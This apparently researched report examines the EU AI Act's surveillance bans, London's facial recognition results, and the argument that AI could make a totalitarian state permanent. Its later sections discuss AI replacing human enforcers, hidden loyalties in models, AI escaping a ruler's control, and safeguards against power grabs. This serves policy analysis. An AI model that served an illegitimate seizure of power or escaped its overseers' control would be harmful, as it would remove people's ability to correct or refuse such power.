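The ban on crime prediction covers AI that relies solely on a person's profile or an assessment of their personality to estimate the risk that they will commit a crime. Police may not, for example, predict terrorism from someone's facial features alone. They may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. They may also predict which streets will see burglaries, even though the extra patrols will then stop the people who live there. The word "solely" weakens the ban, because an officer who adds one relevant fact to a profile can argue that the ban no longer applies.

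Companies and governments may not use AI to collect facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras for a facial recognition database. The ban has no exceptions. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that people do not agree to this use by posting a photograph of themselves. The ban covers a tool that copies billions of faces from social media, but it does not cover the systems that identified Hacker News users, because those collected text.

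Employers, schools and universities may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a call centre may not track its agents' anger through their webcams or voices. But the regulator reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as the face or voice. The ban therefore probably does not cover school software that scans pupils' writing for signs of suicide risk. It also does not stop a call centre from analysing its customers' voices. The Platform Work Directive is stricter for people who work through apps, because it bans automated systems from processing any data about their emotional state.

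Another ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, including by the police. Cameras designed to pick out Uyghur faces, like some of those in Xinjiang, would be illegal in the EU. The ban would not cover a system that estimates age, gender and smoking status from images of the eye, because none of those traits is on the list. It also would not cover software that infers sexual orientation from someone's posts, because posts are not biometric data.

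The most contested ban covers live identification, in which police compare the faces of people in a public place with a watchlist as they walk past. Police may do this only to:

- search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack that is a genuine threat;
- find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

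Even when an exception to the ban applies, a national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. The ban covers a police van scanning shoppers for anyone who is wanted, but not a police force that runs recorded footage through the same software the next day.

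All six bans apply only to AI systems, and the Act's preamble excludes software that just carries out rules written by people. This is a serious gap, because Robodebt's averaging was a fixed rule, and so was much of what Human Rights Watch found in the Xinjiang app. An EU government could probably use such a rule to flag people for buying fuel for someone else's car without breaching Article 5, although it would have to comply with data protection and human rights law.

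### Rules for high-risk systems and automated decisions

Most surveillance that the bans do not cover falls under one or both of two weaker sets of rules. The AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, including software for hiring, welfare, policing and border control, and allows them under certain conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by computers alone.

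| | Article 5 bans | High-risk rules | GDPR right on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Listed AI practices | AI in listed sensitive areas | Any decision by software alone that has legal or similarly serious effects |
| What they require | The practice must stop, apart from the listed exceptions | Risk management, data checks, records and human oversight | A contract, a law or explicit consent must justify the decision, and in general the person can ask for human review |
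| Does involving a human help? | Mostly not | It is one of the conditions | Yes, if the human really decides |
| Applies from | February 2025 | December 2027 for most uses | May 2018 |

The GDPR right is broader than the bans in that it covers fixed rules as well as AI, but narrower in that an organisation can usually avoid it by having a person make the final decision. It would apply to a scheme like Robodebt wherever software alone decided that someone owed money, although a government could still pass a law allowing this with suitable safeguards.

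In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions harder to avoid. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. By the same logic, a welfare office could not avoid the right by having an official routinely approve every flag. The Dutch regulator fined Uber under this right for its automatic suspensions.

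In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It left the surveillance bans unchanged and added two on sexual material, one covering realistic intimate images of a person made without their consent and the other child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national regulators.

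*Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* points out that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. But the delay matters a good deal to people under surveillance, because for another year a welfare model that falls just outside the ban on social scoring need not meet the Act's requirements for accuracy, records or human oversight. Suppliers can also keep selling a model that was on the market before the deadline without meeting the new rules, as long as they do not significantly change its design.

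Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, as *Chapter II* notes, and regulators have been able to impose such fines since August 2025. No regulator appears to have announced a fine or a formal decision under Article 5 by early December 2026, probably partly because governments were late to create national regulators. Some companies may also have quietly withdrawn products, in which case the bans have worked without leaving a record. Each government can decide whether its public bodies face fines, so the highest penalties may not apply to the police.

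### Facial recognition and the Budapest Pride march

Hungary provided an early test of the bans. In March 2025 its parliament banned gatherings that broke a 2021 law against showing homosexuality to minors, which in practice meant Pride marches. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the police could use facial recognition to identify them.

Whether this violated Article 5 depends mainly on timing. Live identification includes identification after a short delay, so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) treat a delay as significant once the person has probably left the place. Hungarian police send images to a state institute, which compares them with a register of official photographs. If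 this had happened while people were still marching, the ban would have applied, and no exception would have covered it, because attending a march is not on the list of serious crimes.

If the police had waited until the next day to identify the marchers, Article 5 would not have applied. The high-risk rules forbid police to search recorded footage indiscriminately, without any link to a crime, and attending the march was only a petty offence. But the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, so until then the AI Act does not stop a government from identifying marchers the day after a march.

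Older law does more than the EU's AI bans to protect protesters. EU rules on police data let police use biometric data only when strictly necessary. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a man's rights to privacy and free expression when the Moscow police used facial recognition to find him after a peaceful one-man protest. Hungary, unlike Russia, is still bound by that court's judgments.

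The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 as an event of the city of Budapest. Most estimates put attendance well above 100,000, and the police later said they would not fine participants. Prosecutors charged the mayor, Gergely Karácsony, for his role in organising the march, but dropped the charges on 4 June 2026 (Reuters, *Hungarian prosecutors drop charges against Budapest mayor for organising Pride march*, 2026). Worthy News' *Hungary Drops Pride-Related Charges After EU Court Ruling* (2026) reports that they did so after the EU's Court of Justice found that the legal basis for the ban violated EU law. A new Hungarian government had taken office in May 2026 (Lavers, *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped*, 2026). The march was legal again later in June, according to Breitling's *Nichts deutet darauf hin, dass die Sicherheitsrisiken in diesem Jahr größer sind* (2026).

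The marchers won, but the court ruled on the law behind the ban on the march, not on the facial recognition. Nobody seems to have obtained a ruling on whether Article 5 forbids Hungary's planned use of it. The large turnout shows that the threat of facial recognition does not always keep people at home, although nobody knows how many stayed away because of it.

### National security, migration and recorded footage

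The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission wants regulators to read such exclusions narrowly. Even so, an EU intelligence agency could use AI to analyse bought location data, the practice at issue between Anthropic and the Pentagon, without breaching the Act. The exemption has some legal basis because the EU's treaties leave national security to each country, but it means the bans do not reach the agencies with the most intrusive powers.

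Migrants also have less protection. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not border posts, where supposed lie-detection software is classed as high-risk rather than banned. The ban on live identification does not apply in border control areas, because they do not count as public places. Police and migration authorities must register their high-risk systems, but in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see. Governments can reasonably argue that they have to check who is crossing a border, which supports comparing a traveller's face with a passport but not guessing from the traveller's expression whether a story is true.

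Critics also object that recorded footage can do most of what live cameras do. The European Parliament wanted a complete ban on live biometric surveillance but gave it up in the December 2023 negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Police have a better case for searching recordings than for live surveillance. After a murder, they may have footage of the killer but no name, and a face search may be the only way to find one. A protester, however, has about as much to fear from a fine a week later as from an arrest on the spot. For protests, the offences that justify a search matter more than how quickly it happens.

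The bans are also limited to selling or using a system in the EU, so a European company could make an emotion recognition system for offices and sell it abroad.

### What live facial recognition has achieved in London

Britain left the EU before the Act existed, and its police have used live facial recognition far more freely than Article 5 would allow. The main user is London's Metropolitan Police. Its cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, and officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone the software flags. The force says it immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match.

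The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The cameras scanned over three million faces and flagged ten people wrongly. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and no false alert led to an arrest.

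The London cameras wrongly flagged about one face in 300,000, whereas the software in the worked example for schools wrongly flagged one in 20 of the pupils who were in no danger. The cameras' lower error rate means that most of their alerts can be right even though very few passers-by are wanted. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 2,900 alerts from January to mid-October. Officers recorded 17 as false and could not confirm about 50 others, so the precision was at least 97%. The recall is unknown because the log cannot show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

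A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, the same log records 221 alerts from about 293,000 faces, and 129 arrests. Officers took no action after about a third of the alerts. The watchlist includes people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop just to check that they are obeying court conditions.

The few errors may not be spread evenly across races. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, though the police called the sample very small and the result not statistically significant. Statistical significance depends on the share of black people among those scanned. If half were black, the chance of eight or more of the ten being black would be about 5%. If 30% were, it would be about one in 600. The disparity may arise because the software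 is worse at telling black faces apart, or because the watchlist contains more black people whom a passer-by could resemble.

London's low error rate also depends on a fairly short watchlist, of about 17,000 people at the start of 2026. Every extra face on the list is another chance of a false match. If the rate of false matches grows in proportion, comparing the same faces with ten million identity photographs would produce

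(1 / 300,000) × (10,000,000 / 17,000) ≈ 1 / 500

false matches per face. In a crowd of 100,000, that is about 200 innocent people. The calculation is rough, since police can make the software stricter at the price of missing more people, but it shows that the London results are no guide to what would happen if a state compared a whole march with its register of citizens.

It is less certain how much crime the cameras prevent. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Met mounted cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 173 arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year. But the police chose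 Croydon partly because it had high crime, and crime in high-crime places often falls the next year anyway. To show that the cameras caused the fall, researchers would need to compare Croydon with similar places without cameras.

Results also vary with the place and the watchlist. In a London trial, the British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, scanned more than half a million faces, with one false alert and no arrests (Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). An accurate system can therefore still be a poor use of officers' time.

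### Britain's plans for a law

No British statute deals specifically with police facial recognition, and the courts have so far accepted the Metropolitan Police's use of it. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* says the court found the Met's use lawful. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using the technology until Parliament legislates, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The group cites the risk of racial bias and the case of a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The Met instead plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

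On 4 November 2026, the UK government announced that it would legislate to give the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties, and to create an independent body to oversee them. Under the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), police would have to believe that wanted people might be in an area before using live facial recognition cameras there, and independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, gender and race. If a force broke the rules, the new body could seek an injunction to stop it from using the technology. The government is meanwhile paying £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that civil liberties groups still call the technology intrusive and indiscriminate.

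The announcement does not mention a judge's approval for each operation or a minimum seriousness for the offence, both of which EU police would need when looking for suspects. Adding these requirements would reduce arrests, since many that the police now make would not qualify. Police could still look for suspected murderers and rapists, whom ministers and police chiefs mention most often when they defend the cameras. Limiting the cameras to serious crimes would also stop a later government from using them, as Hungary planned to, against people whose only offence was attending a banned march.

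## The argument that a surveillance state could become permanent and worse than death

Laws such as the AI Act protect people only while governments obey them, and the most extreme fear about AI surveillance is of a government that nobody could ever again force to obey the law. With good enough AI, a ruler could find opponents before they organised, replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and leave behind a system that kept enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. If one state did this across the whole world, people could not escape or get help from outside. Some writers think such a future could be worse than human extinction.

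Whether a surveillance state could last depends on power and technology, but judging whether life in it would be worse than death requires a different kind of evidence, about the people living there.

### Suffering risk and the wish to be dead

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that humans will not be able to control superintelligent AI, supplied the phrase that links the two questions. In an interview on 2 June 2024, he contrasted existential risk, where everyone is dead, with "suffering risks, where everyone wishes they were dead", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. When Fridman asked for an example, Yampolskiy imagined a malevolent person who sets out to torture all humans for as long as possible, after medicine has ended ageing. He was not talking about surveillance. Fridman objected that people who do great evil mostly seem to think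 they are doing good.

Older definitions of suffering risks are based on the amount of suffering, regardless of what the sufferers want. In an early paper from 2016, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor defined them as risks of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, relative to the suffering already expected in the future. In a 2017 talk, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk as *S-risks*, Max Daniel set the bar at "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far more than has ever existed on Earth. He thought deliberate cruelty accounted for only a tiny part of the risk, and he did not list surveillance as a source. He worried more about artificial minds that suffer without anyone noticing, AI systems that cause suffering as a by-product of some other goal, and conflicts between powerful agents.

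A surveillance state on one planet would meet Daniel's definition only if it lasted a very long time. About 117 billion people have ever been born, and about 130 million are born each year. At that rate, a world state would have to last about 900 years before as many people had been born under it as before it. Daniel's comparison also includes animals, which raises the threshold further.

The philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an "unrecoverable dystopia" fits a surveillance state better. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes it as a world with civilisation intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to the EA Forum, he sorts dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. A surveillance state would presumably have some supporters, at least the people who run it, so it would not be a world where everyone wishes they were dead. Ord's definition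 also covers a world where people want to go on living but humanity has lost the chance to achieve anything better.

The Mound of Sound (2020) quotes a 2017 report by the Global Priorities Project, a research group. The report warned that an especially cruel dictatorship that ruled the whole world for a very long time could arguably be worse than human extinction.

### Why earlier regimes ended

Before modern AI existed, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian state could become permanent. In a summary on Econlib (2005), he pointed out that Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before losing a war, and that the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asked whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck, and answered that a regime lasts if it controls who its next leaders are. But a totalitarian state with freer rivals falls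 behind unless it lets its future leaders learn from abroad, and what they learn tends to weaken their faith in the system.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or longer. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* names three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes and explains how AI might remove each.

| What ended earlier regimes | Example | How AI might remove it |
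|---|---|---|
| Rival states | Nazi Germany, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia | A large lead in AI lets one state conquer the others or threaten them into submission |
| Resistance at home | East Germany in 1989 | Surveillance and lie detection expose opponents early, and autonomous weapons replace soldiers |
| Death of the leader | The Soviet Union after Stalin | An AI system keeps pursuing the ruler's aims, with copies and error correction to prevent change |

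The charity estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying the chance that technology makes permanent rule possible (25%), the chance that someone then attempts it (25%) and the chance that the attempt succeeds (5%):

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%.

All three numbers are guesses, as the charity admits. Guesses of 50%, 50% and 20% would give 5%. Caplan also estimated 5%, but for a world totalitarian government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts at least another thousand. A risk of 0.3% a century adds up to about 3% over ten centuries, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

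Caplan's estimate would fall to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rise to 25% if only one country were left. Suppose those were the only two possibilities, and let *w* be the chance of a single world government. Then

0.25*w* + 0.001(1 − *w*) = 0.05,

which gives *w* ≈ 20%. On this reading, almost all of the risk that worries Caplan comes from the disappearance of rival states. Surveillance at home contributes very little unless they disappear.

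### Resistance and bad information

Critics of the argument doubt that surveillance would make a ruler well informed. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) concludes that the Stasi, despite its files and informers, failed to predict the revolution properly. The Stasi gave the Communist Party a distorted picture of society because its officers shared the party's ideology. Even while the regime was collapsing, the officers believed that presenting party policy more vigorously would satisfy the public.

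Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that officials whose careers depend on the figures they report will manipulate them, and that a machine-learning model trained on those figures will repeat the errors. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which the more a state represses people, the more they hide and the less its AI can learn from their behaviour.

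Errors also cause political problems. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that flagging innocent people creates grievances and overwhelms the security services with useless alerts. If the state raises the threshold to avoid this, it misses more real opponents. Orwell's Thought Police in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are unrealistically good at their job. Caplan notes in Econlib's *The theory and practice of oligarchical collectivism book club commentary part 6* that they make only one clear mistake, arresting a loyal party member, whereas real totalitarian regimes heavily persecute their own followers.

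These objections show that AI would not make a ruler all-knowing, but a ruler may not need to know everything to stay in power. In Xinjiang the authorities detained huge numbers of harmless people, and the system survived because the victims had no way to hold officials accountable for the mistakes. Cameras and phone records also do not depend on people telling the truth. People can hide their opinions more easily than their meetings, and a state that breaks up every meeting can prevent a revolt without knowing what people think.

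### Soldiers, officials and obedient machines

A better reason for doubt is that rulers depend on other people. On 9 October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, the East German security forces had assembled in large numbers but did not attack. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government cannot antagonise its police and army too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and individual officers can refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits.

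Insiders have been a much greater danger to dictators than crowds. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. Surveillance of the public does nothing to prevent a coup, so a ruler would also have to monitor the people who run the surveillance, or replace them with machines.

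*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI supporters than from human ones. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. A regime cannot force software to confess by threatening it, and its systems may develop in ways it can neither predict nor punish. It would also face growing numbers of citizens who had lost their jobs to AI.

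The disagreement is about alignment, meaning how reliably developers can make an AI system do what they intend. Developers cannot yet do this reliably, so a dictator who handed an army to a system like today's would be taking a large risk. If they learn to do it, the objection mostly disappears. Better alignment would make life safer for everyone else, but it would also make a dictator's machines more reliable. A system that escaped the dictator's control would not necessarily treat the public any better.

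Error correction solves only part of the problem of succession. Copies and checks can keep a program's code the same for centuries, but people or machines would still have to interpret a dead ruler's instructions in situations the ruler never imagined. These interpreters would hold real power, and the regime could drift far from its founder's wishes, though it could become harsher as easily as milder.

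### Rival states

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) explains how one country or company might escape all competition. If AI systems could do AI research, each generation would help to build the next, and whoever started first might pull far ahead. Human labour would lose its value, so strikes would no longer hurt the rulers. She also gives reasons this might not happen: the feedback from AI building better AI could be weak, competitors could catch up, and no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income.

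Rivals matter because they punish mistakes. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression gives a dictator more to lose, so he values loyalty above competence and makes worse decisions. One of its examples is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a mistake that other countries' armies could punish. A world state could make equally bad decisions, perhaps causing famines, but would have no rival to exploit them.

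North Korea complicates both sides of the argument. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, passing power from father to son twice, despite bordering a rich democracy and having no AI for most of that time. So a very repressive state can last a long time even with rivals. But 78 years is far short of a thousand, and the state needed closed borders and support from larger countries.

The argument therefore gives reason to guard against a permanent surveillance state, but it doesn't show that one is likely. AI weakens some of the forces that have ended harsh regimes, and it is quite plausible that a single surveillance state could last for generations. A permanent worldwide one would need a decisive lead over its rivals, machines that obeyed it and a solution to the problem of succession, all at the same time.

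### Could a monitored life be worse than death?

Even if such a state were permanent, life in it would not necessarily be worse than death. A regime that lasts a thousand years harms more people than one that lasts eighty, but nobody lives under it for longer than a lifetime.

The fullest evidence comes from people who have lived under very harsh rule, and most of them kept wanting to live. In the informal survey of Uyghurs abroad, about one in four reported having had suicidal thoughts. That is a terrible figure, but most reported none, even after losing homes and relatives. The writer Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, thought suicide had been rare among the prisoners. Researchers have since disputed this, and the surviving records are too poor to settle it.

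Supporters' best reply is that those people still had hope. Prisoners could imagine being freed and dissidents could imagine reform, and a permanent state would take that hope away. This reply can't be tested directly against any past regime. But many people in the past had no good reason to expect change in their lifetime, and they still found reasons to live in family, friends, faith or work. A permanent state would have to destroy these too before its people lost every reason to live.

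It is also uncertain how cruel the rulers would be. Hadshar notes that autocrats repress people partly to protect their own position, so a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to do it. But Caplan writes in his 2008 chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, that past governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power and used the rest to remake people to fit an ideology. A secure ruler might still want to do that. Hadshar also allows that rulers might repress people out of fanaticism or spite.

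Outsiders tend to misjudge whether a life is worse than death. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of 65 people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Many healthy people say they would rather die than live like that, yet 47 of the 65 said they were happy, and only about 7% of those who answered the question about euthanasia wanted it. The respondents were volunteers, and they had carers who wished them well, unlike people living under a hostile state. The survey still shows that people can be wrong when they predict that they would rather die.

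Health economists do have a way to measure whether a state is worse than death. They ask people to compare ten healthy years followed by ten years of a given illness with a shorter life of *x* healthy years and nothing after it. The value of the illness is

(*x* − 10) / 10.

Someone who would accept seven healthy years to avoid the ten years of illness values that illness at −0.3, which is below zero and so worse than death. The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In a British scale from the 1990s, about 35% of the possible health states had negative values. In an English scale published in 2018, with a revised questionnaire and method, only about 5% did.

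Researchers could ask former residents of closely watched places the same kind of question, with years under surveillance in place of years of illness. They could also ask the Columbia question about wishing to be dead, and compare people who were only watched with people who were also detained. Nobody seems to have done this. People still living there could not answer freely, and those who left may differ from those who stayed.

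People are the best judges of whether their own lives are worth living. They can be wrong, since research on adaptation suggests that people can learn to accept too little, so an outsider can say that a contented population is oppressed. Saying that its members would be better off dead when they disagree is a much bigger step, and governments that have made such judgements about others have used them to justify killing. The possibility of a permanent surveillance state is also not a reason for anyone alive today to want to die. Even the people who worry about it most give it a small probability and think that people can still prevent it.

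A state that nobody could criticise, leave or replace would be a catastrophe even if everyone in it wanted to live, so opponents of permanent surveillance do not need to argue that it would be worse than death.

### The case for more surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the opposite possibility, that the world might need intense surveillance to survive. In his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials. Among billions of people, a few would use one, and punishing them afterwards would not help.

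The hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition, in which police cannot reliably prevent crimes and no authority can make all countries cooperate. To show what leaving that condition might involve, Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert a human officer to suspicious behaviour.

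Critics often treat this as Bostrom's recommendation. 80,000 Hours calls that a mistake, because the paper asks what would follow if such a technology existed. UnHerd quotes Bostrom listing as an existential risk a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia" that nobody could overthrow.

The critical essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that the hypothesis breaks the usual link between political liberty and technological progress, because progress becomes a reason to restrict liberty. A commenter on the essay notes that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also protect people from a dangerous biological invention, so surveillance would not be the only answer. These defences would not require monitoring what people say at home.

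Caplan's objection is that the cure may be worse than the disease. On Econlib (2008) he argues that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophes could be paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism. His own figures allow a rough test. If moving from many countries to one raises the chance of lasting totalitarianism from 0.1% to 25%, and *k* is how bad that outcome is compared with extinction, then a world government is worth the risk only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

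*k* × 25 percentage points.

If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a government with a 25% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 25 points to be worth creating. If permanent tyranny is only a tenth as bad, a reduction of 2.5 points would be enough. So people who think a surveillance state would be worse than death should be the most reluctant to build one as protection against extinction. But Caplan's 25% is a guess about governments that do not exist, and the chance would be much lower for an agency that only inspected laboratories.

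Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest as a reason to prepare for particular dangerous technologies. Until someone invents a technology that would destroy civilization by default, it does not justify watching everyone. Monitoring sales of a few hazardous materials is also far less intrusive than monitoring every conversation.

### Limits that would keep a way out

Many proposals try to preserve people's ability to refuse orders in some form. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that military AI refuse to take part in coups and that extreme actions require several independent authorisations. Hadshar lists training AI to follow the law, checking models for hidden loyalty to a person or small group, and protecting employees who report abuses. She recognises that these measures would help most before anyone had seized power, since a ruler already in control could remove them.

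Other proposals aim to keep power spread out. Hadshar suggests giving legislators and auditors access to the most capable AI systems, and building data centres in several democracies. 80,000 Hours favours international bodies that intrude as little as possible and leave countries to handle any risk they can manage alone. On Caplan's figures, preserving many independent countries would do more than any of the other proposals.

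Barez and colleagues propose mathematically verifiable records of each system's use, so that journalists and campaigners could check whether officials had followed the rules. They concede that officials acting in bad faith might disclose only the favourable parts of an explanation. Encryption and better computer security would help citizens directly, though 80,000 Hours warns that criminals and totalitarian states could use them too.

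Some of these efforts could backfire. Hadshar points out that publicising ways to seize power might inspire people to try them, and that stricter government control of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

Daniel's toy example of a different kind of limit was an AI system that would shut itself down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, but it would prevent suffering from lasting for ever. Surveillance laws can have expiry dates for the same reason, on a much shorter timescale. Section 702 had one, but the agencies went on collecting after it lapsed, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that surveillance will end.
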